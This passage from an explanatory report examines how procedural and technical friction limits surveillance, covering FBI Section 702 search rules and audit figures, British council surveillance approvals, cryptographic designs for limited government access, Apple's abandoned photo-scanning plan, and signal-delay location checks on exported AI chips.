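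The DOJ Office of the Inspector General judged which of the FBI's changes had helped, but it did not try to measure the effect of each one, because the FBI had introduced so many in a few years.

| Change | When | Who prompted it | Inspector General's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason | 2019, tightened in 2021 and 2023 | Surveillance court | Probably helped, by making users think and giving auditors something to check |
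| Opt-in default | Summer 2021 | Justice Department leaders | "Major impact"; removed most accidental searches |
| Attorney approval of batches | June 2021, all batches from September 2023 | FBI | Helped; only two searches in batches have failed the legal standard since September 2023, against tens of thousands in 2019–21 |
| Senior approval of sensitive searches | March 2022 | Justice Department leaders | Probably helped; none found to fail the standard since April 2024 |
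| Escalating penalties | June 2023 | FBI, after questions from Congress | Probably helped, but may also deter proper searches |
| Approval of every search for an American | April 2024 | Congress | Probably helped |
| Ban on searches solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions | April 2024 | Congress | Officials say it ended a common violation |

The ban replaced a weaker rule from 2018, when Congress required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches for evidence of a crime. The FBI never applied for one, although the Justice Department reported several searches that had needed it. The department also reported that in three months the FBI had run no searches using Americans' details purely to find evidence of a crime, which the court said "strains credulity". The 2018 rule applied only if agents classified their own searches as being for evidence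 of a crime, and the new ban still depends partly on the purpose they select.

### What the counts include

The government's count of FBI searches using Americans' details fell by more than 99 per cent between 2021 and 2025, with each year running from December to November.

| Year ending in November | Searches | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
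| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The figures count distinct search terms. If ten agents search for the same email address, it counts once, but one person's name, passport number and two phone numbers count as four. A company counts as an American if it is incorporated in the United States. If a batch contains the phone numbers of 49 foreigners and one American, all 50 count as searches for Americans. The FBI adopted that rule so that the safeguards would apply to the whole batch, but as a result a few large batches can dominate a year's total.

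### Which changes caused the falls

Large batches explain the peak in 2021. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports 3,171,012 searches for the first half of the year and 223,041 for the second, a fall of 93 per cent after the default changed. (The two add up to more than the yearly figure, probably because they include repeated terms.) Almost all of the first-half searches came from several batches that one user ran to look for potential American victims of a Russian cyber threat. If that user accounted for 93 per cent of the first-half total, everyone else ran about 222,000 searches, nearly the same as in the second half. The fall within 2021 is therefore weak evidence of the new default's effect.

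In April 2022 the surveillance court compared two three-month periods and called the new default the "only apparent explanation" for the decline. The board names two other explanations, the end of the Russian case and the approval rule for large batches.

Comparing 2020 with 2022 avoids the peak and still shows a fall of 86 per cent. Between those two years, the FBI changed the default, replaced the menu of reasons and restricted large batches, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The change to the default probably caused much of the fall, since it is the only one of the three aimed at accidental searches. Users gain nothing from searches they don't know they are making, so one extra click is enough to prevent them.

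The new Act's approval rule came too late to explain most of the next big fall, in 2024. The rule took effect on 20 April, 141 days into the counting year. At the 2023 rate, the FBI would have run about 22,000 searches in those 141 days. It ran 5,518 in the entire year, so the rate must have dropped by at least three quarters before anyone needed approval for an ordinary search.

Several changes from 2023 could explain that earlier drop. The FBI introduced penalties in June. In September it began requiring the written reason before the search instead of after it, extended attorney approval to every batch and removed Section 702 data from one of its two main search tools. Attorneys approved 53 batches in the autumn of 2022, one in the autumn of 2023 and none that winter. With several hundred terms in each batch, that decline alone would remove tens of thousands of searches a year.

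Batches may also explain the rise in 2025. Searches run in batches increased from 673 to 3,486, which is more than the increase in the total. If all of them counted as searches for Americans, the remaining searches fell from about 4,850 to 3,930. The FBI told the board that staff had become more familiar with the batch rules, that operational activity had increased, and that it had to search more often for material it was required to give defendants in criminal cases. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence attributes the continued low numbers to technical and policy controls and to individual caution.

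### Whether friction removed the right searches

A drop in searches is not a success if friction stops proper searches but not improper ones, which can happen in the simple model of friction. Here the share of improper searches seems to have fallen. Among the searches that the Justice Department reviewed, about 9.4 per cent failed the legal standard in 2021, 3.1 per cent in 2022, and less than 1 per cent in the year after the 2024 Act. The earlier rates come from samples of field offices, which the oversight board warns may not represent the whole FBI.

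In a rough before-and-after test of the 2021 changes, the FBI's internal auditors found that 82 per cent of 2,159 sampled searches met the standard in the year to March 2021, and 96 per cent of 558 did between July 2021 and March 2022. Both samples included data from other surveillance programmes. Much of the improvement came before the FBI required approval for each search, probably because most improper searches came from accident or misunderstanding, which reminders and defaults can prevent. The results are much weaker evidence about an agent with a private motive who is prepared to invent a reason.

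Department lawyers have audited every labelled search for an American since April 2024. In the first year they examined 9,089, including repeats, and found that 127 broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard, 37 because of typing errors, 13 because they lacked a filter that should have narrowed the results, and only 18 because the agent lacked sufficient facts. Another 49 met the standard but lacked an attorney's approval, nearly half of them in the first two months.

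The audit depends on agents labelling their searches correctly, but having to write a reason for each search for an American gives them a motive to mislabel it. One employee labelled a search for an American as foreign to see the results without writing a reason. In 2021 the department found more than 60,000 labelling errors, over 90 per cent of which were searches for Americans that had not been labelled as such. After the 2024 Act, lawyers checked 10,667 searches labelled as foreign in 18 field offices and one headquarters division, and found that 64 of them, or 0.6 per cent, were for Americans. Even at that low rate, a million searches labelled as foreign would include 6,000 for Americans, nearly as many as the official count of searches for Americans for 2025.

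A written reason helps most when an auditor can check it against other information, as with Flock's case codes. The department's lawyers can ask the agent for the facts behind a search and review the related investigation. Some officials want written reasons for foreign searches as well, because agents questioned months later may not remember why they ran a search.

Searches about politicians, political organisations and journalists face the most friction and need the approval of the FBI's deputy director. Some requests have waited for weeks or months. Paul Abbate, who was deputy director until January 2025, told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he had refused several, either because of "optics" or because the FBI could get the information less intrusively. The FBI keeps no record of refused requests, so nobody can calculate the refusal rate.

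Despite this friction, sensitive searches, which also include those about religious organisations, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told the oversight board that the likely causes were operational need and greater familiarity with the rules. That may be right, but when one senior official approves the searches, the safeguard also depends on who that official is. The 2024 Act bars political appointees from approving these searches, but the FBI counts only its director as a political appointee. Dan Bongino, who came from outside the bureau to become deputy director in March 2025, could therefore approve them.

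### Searches that agents may be skipping

Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they were very worried about the decline in searches. They fear that agents now avoid searches they ought to run and that the FBI could miss a threat as a result. They blame the long approval form, repeated questions from two sets of auditors, and fear of penalties that some staff call "FISA jail". Since many searches return nothing, an agent may decide that a search isn't worth the effort and risk.

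The fear is out of proportion to the penalties, but a slow procedure can deter people even if it clears almost all of them. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 cases under its new disciplinary procedure. It found negligence in six and referred one more employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. But some employees waited months for a decision, and the FBI can suspend a person's access in the meantime.

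The evidence that agents are skipping useful searches is weak. None of the agents interviewed said they were personally reluctant to search, although they had heard of colleagues who were. Neither the FBI, the Justice Department nor its Inspector General has analysed why the number of searches fell. Nobody has publicly identified a threat that the FBI missed because an agent didn't search.

The concern is still worth testing, because some of the lost searches may have been useful. The 2021 batches were meant to find people whom Russian hackers might attack. In 2025 the FBI used at least 786 search terms mainly to protect the person it was searching for. A search with no results can also clear someone whose name resembles a suspect's. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board says that searches for Americans have helped avert threats to life and infrastructure since 2023, but the public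 version of its report gives outsiders few details to check this.

The board also reports anecdotal evidence from the Justice Department that some staff now read Section 702 data by hand instead of searching it. If so, the friction may harm privacy, because someone who reads a whole set of messages sees more than someone who retrieves one person's. This would still look like an improvement in the official count, because fewer searches would be recorded.

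One field office has avoided some of these problems while requiring more than the law does. Since June 2023 it has required a written reason and an attorney's approval for every Section 702 search, including searches for foreigners. Staff there said the work was manageable and that they liked the "top cover" of having an attorney share responsibility for the decision. Most people interviewed across the FBI also wanted a practice system where new staff could learn to write searches without risking a violation, but the main search system is too old to support one. Attorney approval and a practice system would both make staff less afraid of mistakes without making improper searches easier.

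### A filter that nobody counted

The other main criticism is that the official counts were too low. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, and press reports say that filtering tools let agents make searches that nobody counted. The government accepts that one such tool existed, a "participants" filter that the FBI's main system had offered since 2014. After a first search, an agent could select a foreign target's email address or phone number, see a list of everyone in contact with it, then choose one person and read that person's messages.

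The Justice Department noticed the filter in August 2024 and decided in February 2025 that each use counted as a new search. If the search was for an American, the agent should have written a reason and, from April 2024, obtained approval. The software had not prompted agents for either and had not recorded the filter's use. The FBI switched the filter off that month and later restored it with the usual prompts and logging.

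The department thinks that if the first search met the legal standard, most uses of the filter, though not necessarily all, would have met it too, because the filter only narrowed the results. It found no sign that agents had used the filter for sensitive searches or purely to find evidence of a crime, but it had no past records to check. The oversight board's staff, in a report the board did not vote on, considers the privacy risk minimal because the agent could almost always have seen the same messages in the original results.

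That argument shows that the filter gave agents little new data. It doesn't resolve the whole criticism, because the approval rule is meant to control when an agent singles out an American in data collected about foreigners, and the filter also singled out Americans. The filter's effect on the trend is also unknown. It was available throughout 2024 and its use wasn't recorded, so the published count of 5,518 for that year is a minimum. Unrecorded use would have had to grow enormously to account for the fall from 57,094, but nobody can rule out that some agents switched to the filter as ordinary searches became harder.

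The department's auditors had no direct access to the system, so they worked from logs that the FBI produced. Those logs didn't record use of the filter, and the auditors learned of it only when they visited a field office. The designer of an AI monitoring tool can avoid this gap by applying the rules to any operation that isolates one person's or company's records, whatever its name. Auditors also need to use the tool themselves, because they can't tell from reading a log that a type of record is missing.

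### The law expired and collection continued

Congress renewed Section 702 for only two years in 2024, so that it would have to reconsider the power in 2026. Lawmakers had long warned of the risks of letting it expire, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction*. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the surveillance court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the law allows collection until a certification expires. The sunset clause therefore could not end collection until about nine months after the lapse.

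One argument for such an overlap is that a deadlock in Congress would otherwise cut off intelligence overnight. In 2025, 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained Section 702 information from the National Security Agency. But the overlap also removes most of the pressure a deadline is meant to create. To keep that pressure, a legislature can forbid any certification to run past the deadline, or allow only a short period for winding the programme down.

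The safeguards had their own expiry dates. The court approves the search rules each year as part of a package, so their approval steps should last as long as the certification. But under the 2024 Act, the Justice Department's duty to audit every search was to end by 20 April 2026, before the power itself lapsed. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General had urged the department to keep reviewing every search. In 2025 the FBI moved its own audit office, which had never been fully staffed, into another division and abolished the post of the senior official who ran it.

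In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA asked Congress to restore and extend the power. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want to do so before the newly elected members take their seats. One way is to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) objects that the new Democratic majority would probably reform the programme if Congress waited. As of 18 November, nobody had decided whether to include the renewal in the defence bill.

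The main reform in dispute would require the government to get a warrant before searching for an American's communications. Under the present rules, an FBI attorney approves a colleague's search. A judge from outside the FBI would be more independent, but the extra step could also lead agents to skip more searches, which officials fear is already happening.

### Magistrates and British councils

Britain began requiring an outsider's approval for much more ordinary surveillance. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, best known for its role in fighting terrorism and serious crime, also let local councils watch people covertly, and a council's own officials could authorise it. In 2008 Poole council in southern England followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that this surveillance was unlawful.

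Since November 2012, councils in England and Wales have needed a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance under the Act. The suspected offence must also carry a possible prison sentence of at least six months, with exceptions for selling alcohol or tobacco to children. A magistrate has to judge whether a particular operation is justified, and may come to trust a council whose applications are usually sound. The sentence threshold rules out whole categories of cases, such as those about school places, without anyone having to judge the council's reasons. Both requirements began on the same day, so yearly totals of authorisations can't show how much effect each one had.

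Those totals would also miss some surveillance. The 2000 Act gives councils legal protection for operations they authorise under it, but it doesn't make every other operation unlawful. A council can still watch someone suspected of a minor offence outside the Act, without a magistrate's approval, if it accepts the risk of a challenge under human rights law. A fall in authorisations after 2012 could mean that councils watched fewer people or that they stopped asking for approval. An inspector would also need records of operations outside the Act to tell the difference.

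## Making access costly by technical design

Requiring a magistrate's approval limits access only if people follow the rules. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have looked for limits that depend instead on mathematics or on where the data are stored. Most of their designs concern police access to encrypted messages, and few have gone into general use.

An encryption key is a long random number that software uses to scramble and unscramble a message. A key of n bits (binary digits) has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it. A desktop computer can try every 40-bit key, but no government can try every 128-bit key.

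In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but allowed the authorities to decrypt them. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) describes how two government agencies were each to hold part of every chip's key and supply it on a legitimate request. This arrangement, known as key escrow, sets no technical limit on how many people's calls can be decrypted. If both agencies cooperate, computers can decrypt a million people's calls almost as easily as one person's.

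### Escrowing only part of a key

In 1995 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed that the authorities hold most, but not all, of each key. Denning (1997) explains in *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* that the full key has 256 bits. An escrow agent holds 208 of them, and the user's software picks the other 48 at random for each conversation or file. A thief still has 2^256 possible keys to try. Police who obtain the 208 bits have 2^48 left to try, or about 281 trillion, which would have taken about a minute on special hardware.

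The number of withheld bits determines how much the authorities can read. If each message takes a minute to open, one machine could open 1,440 messages a day. Withholding ten more bits would raise the time per message to about 17 hours, so the machine could open about 513 a year.

Bellare and Goldwasser (1996), in *Encapsulated Key Escrow*, argue for this delay because a trustworthy government may give way to an untrustworthy one, which under full escrow could recover everyone's keys at once. But they also found weaknesses in partial escrow. The authorities cannot check that a user has deposited the right bits, and some kinds of encryption may allow a shortcut to the missing ones. Some later versions also let officials guess the missing bits in advance, so a government could spend years quietly working them out, then recover all the keys on the day it seized the escrowed bits.

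The proposed remedy is a "time capsule", a scrambled copy of the key that takes a set amount of computing to open. Several trustees each hold a piece of the capsule, and nobody can start the computation until enough of them combine their pieces. Any design that relies on delay must prevent an early start, because officials who could finish the computation before getting permission would face no delay afterwards.

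### Splitting a key among several holders

Secret sharing, which Shamir published in 1979, divides such a capsule, or any key, among n holders. Any k of them can rebuild the secret, but a group of k − 1 learns nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 42 and any two of five people should be able to recover it. The designer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 42, such as y = 42 + 7x, and gives each person one point on it. At x = 1 to 5, the values of y are 49, 56, 63, 70 and 77. The first and third holders know that the line rises by 14 over two steps, so they can trace it back to 42. The first holder alone can't find the secret, because a line through 49 could cross the axis at any point. To require three holders, the designer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, requiring k holders takes a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real systems work with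 remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a group one share short can't rule out any possible secret.

Faster computers don't weaken this limit, because computation can't replace the information in a missing share. But secret sharing doesn't restrict the volume of access. If k holders agree to rebuild one key, they can also rebuild all the others whose shares they hold.

A rebuilt key also keeps working after the investigation ends. Denning describes an alternative, threshold decryption, in which each holder uses their share of the key to partially decrypt each message and never hands the share over. The holders must take part in every decryption, so they can stop when a warrant expires. However, this may be too slow for listening to live calls.

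Who holds the shares of a key matters as much as how many holders there are, since k people who answer to the same minister provide little protection. In *A Roadmap for Exceptional Access Research*, Varia (2018) describes dividing a key between government agencies, between a government and a technology company, or even between countries. He warns that companies have had trouble verifying that a request comes from the police and has a court's approval.

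Monteiro describes a more unusual design called "judge, jury and encryptioner". Custodians such as courts and universities jointly prepare a request to unlock a phone. Police must then find randomly chosen members of the public, whose devices must approve the request. Having to visit these "jurors" makes secret or mass use difficult. The designers admit that the system would fail if the police secretly coerced all the custodians or routinely silenced the jurors.

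### Making a fixed share of messages readable

*Translucent Cryptography* (Bellare and Rivest, 1999) proposed letting the authorities read only a fixed fraction, p, of messages. With p = 0.4, police who record 100 encrypted conversations can expect to read about 40 and will never read the others.

The government publishes m public encryption keys but has the matching decryption keys for only a of them. A mathematical relationship among the public keys prevents it from secretly having more. For each message, the sender's software picks one of the m keys at random, encrypts a copy of the message's own key with it, and attaches that copy to the message. The government can decrypt the copy with probability p = a/m. Senders don't know which keys the government can decrypt, so criminals take a risk with every message. At p = 0.02, the chance that the government can read at least one of 100 messages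 is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 per cent.

The fraction limits how much of each person's correspondence the government can read, but not how many people it can monitor. At p = 0.02, a government that recorded a billion messages a day could easily read 20 million of them. Bellare and Rivest therefore suggest also locking the attached copy with a judge's key, so that the police need a warrant.

Bellare and Rivest acknowledge that users can defeat the system by encrypting a message before putting it through the official software. Also, when the police present decrypted messages in court, the sender can work out which keys the government can use and avoid them afterwards. The remedy for this is to publish many sets of keys. Cao and Liu (2014), in *A Note on the Bellare-Rivest Protocol for Translucent Cryptography*, deny that the protocol can give a government partial access.

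Bellare and Rivest imagined that Congress would choose p, and said it could later raise or lower it. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, suggested a variant, probably to tease them. Under it, the police could read 1 per cent of messages without a warrant, another 20 per cent if those looked suspicious, and the rest with a court order. Bellare and Rivest replied that this would be easy to build. The same mathematics can therefore enforce a strict limit or a very loose one. However, raising p later would not open old messages, because the software determines whether each message can be opened at the time it is sent.

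### Putting a price on each message

The computer scientists Charles Wright and Mayank Varia proposed "crypto crumple zones" in 2018, naming them after the parts of a car that collapse in a crash to protect the passengers. They aimed to restore the expense that once made surveillance rare.

A messaging app normally picks each key at random from at least 2^128 possibilities. In their design, the app uses that random number to select a key from a much smaller set, which anyone who can afford the electricity can search. In The CyberWire's *Crypto crumple zones* (2018), an interview with both men, Wright put the cost of a search at about $1,000 for 2^60 keys and $1 million for 2^70. They based the search on the calculation used in Bitcoin mining because its cost is well known.

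If each message were protected only by its own puzzle, a criminal could spend $1,000 to read a message worth $10,000. Anyone who wants to read messages must therefore first solve a separate entry puzzle, which Wright estimated would cost between $150 million and $2 billion. *A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata* (Wright and Varia, 2018) gives the total cost of opening n messages as C = I + M × n, where I is the entry cost and M is the cost per message.

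Suppose the entry puzzle costs $1 billion to solve (I) and each message costs $10,000 to open (M). Opening 5,000 messages then costs $1.05 billion, or $210,000 each, but the next one costs only $10,000. The entry puzzle keeps out criminals but doesn't restrain a government that has already solved it, and may even tempt officials to open more messages to justify the expense. GCN (2018) reports Varia's advice to change this puzzle every year or two, which would make the entry cost recur.

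Designers can also set separate prices for each region, app, user or message. A high price per user and a low price per message would suit a warrant for one suspect's phone, because police rarely know in advance which messages will matter.

The same method can protect records a company holds about its customers. In Wright and Varia's example, a phone company encrypts each call record with its own key, which costs $8 to break. Monitoring someone who makes 100 calls a month would cost the authorities $9,600 a year, and monitoring 300 million Americans at that rate would cost $2.88 trillion. A register of data-centre customers could work in the same way, provided that the company kept no readable copy that a court could demand.

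Requiring a computation for each search uses resources that can't be recovered. A legal fee of $10,000 per search would be simpler and would waste no electricity, but if one part of government pays another, the treasury can refund the fee.

Putting a price on access gives the least protection to the people a corrupt government most wants to watch. Wright conceded that the design does little for a leaker like Edward Snowden, a candidate for high office or the head of a large company, because their messages may be worth more than they cost to open. He also said it would not help in a dictatorship.

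The design also does not check for a warrant. The authorities break the keys on their own machines, so no carrier's employee has to act and no outsider has a log. Monteiro describes another proposal, ARLEAS, that requires a judge's authorisation and opens a message only after someone has published information about the interception in a public ledger. If the judge and the police conspired, they could still read the message, but they would leave a public trace.

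According to *Crumpled and Abraded Encryption* (Griffy, 2019), the entry puzzle also had a technical weakness. It relied on prime numbers and similar values that were hard to analyse and could conceal a back door, which might have let whoever chose them skip the entry cost. Griffy replaced the puzzle with one built from hash functions, the kind of one-way calculation that Bitcoin uses.

### When the price falls

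At $10,000 a search, an agency with an annual budget of $50 million can afford 5,000 searches a year. If the puzzle stays the same while computing gets cheaper, the same budget buys more searches each year. The table compares a cost that halves every two and a half years with one that halves every 18 months, the rate Wright mentioned.

| Years after launch | Searches if cost halves every 2.5 years | Searches if cost halves every 18 months |
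|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 20,000 | about 50,000 |
| 10 | 80,000 | about 508,000 |

To keep the number at 5,000, somebody has to add one bit to the puzzle each time the cost halves, so Varia wants the difficulty to be adjustable. But whoever adjusts it controls how far the surveillance reaches, and can expand it sixteenfold in ten years by doing nothing, without proposing a new purpose or asking for a larger budget. A law could prevent this by fixing the price rather than the number of bits, and requiring an independent body to recalculate the bits every year.

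Raising the difficulty affects only new messages. If the police store an encrypted message that costs $10,000 to open today, they can open it for $625 in ten years, even if the cost halves only every two and a half years. Wright sees this as a benefit because detectives could return to an unsolved murder when the evidence becomes affordable. But a politician's old messages would also become cheaper to open, so a costly design still needs a limit on how long the encrypted data is kept.

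The price can also collapse suddenly if someone finds a better method. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that one of its AI models, working with a researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. A comparable flaw in a 60-bit puzzle would leave 30 bits of work and cut the cost of solving it from $1,000 to about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

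Something similar has happened to a cost that nobody imposed on purpose. *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) reports that in March 2016 the FBI paid $900,000 for help getting into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. That September, a Cambridge researcher showed that it could be done with $100 of equipment. A high price may therefore be a poor measure of how difficult access really is.

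### Leaving the data where they are

Other designs keep the data from the authorities and give them only an answer. Monteiro recounts how the FBI tried to identify a gang that had robbed banks in three cities. It obtained lists of the phones that had connected to masts near the banks, and looked for numbers on all three lists. The search led to a suspect, but it also gave the FBI data about 149,999 people. Researchers later designed a protocol that would compare encrypted lists and reveal only the numbers they had in common, so the FBI would have had no large collection to reuse.

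The Covid-19 pandemic provided a national test of this approach. Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. Phones running the app exchanged temporary codes over Bluetooth and recorded which other phones had been nearby. Users who tested positive uploaded this record to the health ministry, which could turn the codes back into phone numbers and call their contacts. The government said it would use the data only for contact tracing.

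In January 2021 a minister told Singapore's parliament that the police could also demand the data under the general law of criminal procedure, and it emerged that they had already done so in a murder case. By then nearly four-fifths of residents had joined. The following month parliament restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime. As with the German lorry toll, a general power to seize evidence had overridden a specific promise. Germany's parliament had banned seizure, but Singapore's kept an exception for the police.

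Apple and Google released a different system in May 2020. Phones again exchanged changing codes, but each phone stored the codes it received only on the device. A user who tested positive could publish the keys that had generated their phone's codes. Every other phone downloaded the published keys, checked them against its stored codes and warned its owner of a match. The central server had no record of who had met whom, so the police could not get a list of contacts from it.

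Health officials also couldn't see how an outbreak was spreading through a group, or telephone people who ignored the warning. Some governments had wanted a central system for these reasons, but Apple restricted how their apps could use Bluetooth in the background. Britain gave up its own design in June 2020, partly because it worked poorly on iPhones. Two companies had therefore limited public health policy as well as police use.

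Even this design depended on careful programming. In 2021 researchers found that Android phones were writing the Bluetooth codes to a system log that some preinstalled apps could read, and Google issued a fix. Nobody had decided to widen access, but the data had still reached a log that was not part of the published design.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The plan combined several of the limits described above.

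The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo, a short code that stays the same if someone resizes or slightly alters the picture. It would compare this with a scrambled list of fingerprints of known abuse images, but could not tell whether there was a match. It would then attach an encrypted voucher to the upload. Each matching photo would give Apple one share of a key. With about 30 matches, Apple could rebuild the key and look at low-resolution copies of those photos. If its staff confirmed the match, they would report the account to the American clearing house for such cases.

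The threshold mainly protected against accidental matches. If one innocent photo in a million matched by accident, an account with 10,000 photos would have about a 1 per cent chance of a single false match, but 30 independent ones would be practically impossible. The threshold gave less protection against deliberate false matches. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting software from iPhones and produced unrelated images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that a second, private check on its servers would catch such fakes.

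Apple would include a fingerprint in the list only if at least two child-protection organisations, under different governments, had supplied it. That way, one government could not add a banned cartoon by pressuring its own national organisation. Apple also planned to ship the same list to every country and to publish a code that would let outsiders check this.

Despite these protections, security researchers and civil-liberties groups objected that the scanner could look for anything added to the list, and that the two-source rule was a company policy that Apple could change or a law could override. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter, its head of user privacy made largely the same arguments as the critics, writing that scanning everyone's private photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to bulk surveillance.

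Apple instead let users encrypt most of their iCloud data, including photos, so that Apple itself could not read it. Monteiro reports that British officials then issued an order against this feature, and that Apple disabled it in Britain while challenging the order. A technical limit is therefore weak if it depends on a company's ability to refuse a government, even when the company is one of the richest in the world.

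### The objection to building access in

The best-known critics of such systems are a group of cryptographers and security engineers who have published three joint reports, each with Hal Abelson as first author. The group includes Rivest, who had helped devise translucent cryptography. In their 1997 and 2015 reports, on key escrow and other government access, they argue that any added means of access makes a system more complex and creates a target for thieves, such as a vault of keys. Such access also conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of discarding each session's key so that someone who later breaks in cannot read earlier messages.

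A proposal by the software designer Ray Ozzie shows how a design can introduce a security flaw. Police would seize a locked phone, read a code from its screen and send the code to the manufacturer, which would return the means to unlock the phone. Monteiro recounts that the cryptographer Eran Tromer thought of an attack as soon as he heard the plan. A criminal who had stolen a victim's phone could program a decoy to display that phone's code, then let the police seize the decoy. When the police typed in the manufacturer's answer, the decoy would send it to the criminal, who could then unlock the stolen phone. In Clipper, by contrast, nobody ever found a flaw that exposed people's calls, only one that let users evade the escrow.

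The group's third report, *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), concerns scanning on the user's own device. Abelson and colleagues argue that nothing in the technology limits it to abuse images, and that users can't check what it looks for because the list is secret. Whoever controls the list decides what the scan looks for, so a government that wants to add political material need only ask for new entries. Apple's two-source rule would have made this harder for a government acting alone, but not for two that cooperated.

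Designers have answered some of these points. Crumple zones need no store of keys, and Varia says they are compatible with forward secrecy. Stefan Savage, who proposed another scheme for seized phones, points out that manufacturers already guard the keys that approve software updates, which would be just as dangerous in the wrong hands. Critics reply that a company uses its update keys perhaps once a month, whereas police requests would arrive every day and more staff would need access. Varia suggests handling police requests on the same schedule as updates, which would meet that objection but slow investigations.

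They also argue that refusing to build such systems doesn't leave everyone's messages safe. Varia writes that over half the world's population lives in countries whose laws already require that the authorities be able to recover encrypted content, often by cruder means. Elsewhere, police buy tools that exploit undiscovered flaws in phones, which gives them a reason to want those flaws left unrepaired. Wright wants a fallback in case a legislature threatens to ban strong encryption. But Varia says that no existing proposal is strong enough to use on its own, and that nothing can stop less scrupulous governments from copying an American mandate.

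Monteiro thinks both sides have concentrated too much on security. An access system that hackers could not break would answer the usual objections, but it would still intrude on the phones of people who are not suspected of anything. That concern matters less for a register of a few dozen AI developers than for a scanner on a billion phones, so the number of people a tool covers is important even if its cryptography is sound.

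## Limiting tools that monitor AI computing and AI use

Checks on AI chips and data centres mostly concern the companies that own or rent them, but an AI company that scans its users' conversations examines what hundreds of millions of people type, including things some of them would not tell a friend. Both kinds of monitoring expanded in 2025 and 2026, each for a reason that was hard to dispute.

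### How signal delay locates a chip

The United States restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by buying chips through other countries. A location check could reveal smuggled chips. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server times the reply.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip whose reply arrives after t milliseconds is within 100 × t km of the sender. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip is at most 2,000 km away. Winding cables and network equipment slow the signal, so the real distance is usually much shorter. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't easily make it look closer.

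Whether 2,000 km is precise enough depends on where the server is. The southern tip of Hainan, a Chinese island, is just under 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 20-millisecond reply to a Singapore server would not quite rule out China. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, might reply in 8 milliseconds, which would place it within 800 km of the server and therefore outside China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply to a server in the same city in little more than a millisecond to rule out China.

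A determined smuggler could cheat in two ways. The smuggler could build a microwave link, since radio signals travel about 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in fibre. To allow for this, a cautious inspector would assume that a chip with a 20-millisecond round trip could be up to 3,000 km away. The smuggler could also extract the chip's secret key and leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer on behalf of a chip in China.

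A coarse location check can therefore enforce an export rule in much of the world while revealing little about a customer. Data centres don't move, their addresses are seldom secret, and the people renting the chips may be on another continent. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location can be verified to within about 20 miles at best. That might identify a particular data centre, but not who was using it.

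The rest of each reply reveals more because it identifies a chip and a time. A year of replies shows when a company bought chips, moved them or switched them off, which its competitors and investors would like to know. Checking weekly instead of every minute reduces the records per chip from 525,600 a year to 52. If the server keeps only the date of the last successful check, it holds one record per chip.

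### From optional maintenance to compulsory tracking

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, has already built a tool that estimates a chip's location from signal delay. In December 2025, Nvidia described its monitoring software as an optional service that customers would install themselves to watch for faults and wasted power. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* (2025) reported Nvidia's assurance that the service included no hardware tracking technology and could not change how a chip behaved, but reporters immediately saw that it could help trace smuggled chips.

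Within a year, what appears to be the same tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, had become a requirement for some cloud providers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that providers had to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would also require the tool at all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that buy AI chips and rent them out) outside the United States. The stated purpose was now to combat "possible smuggling and diversion", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The system already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement.

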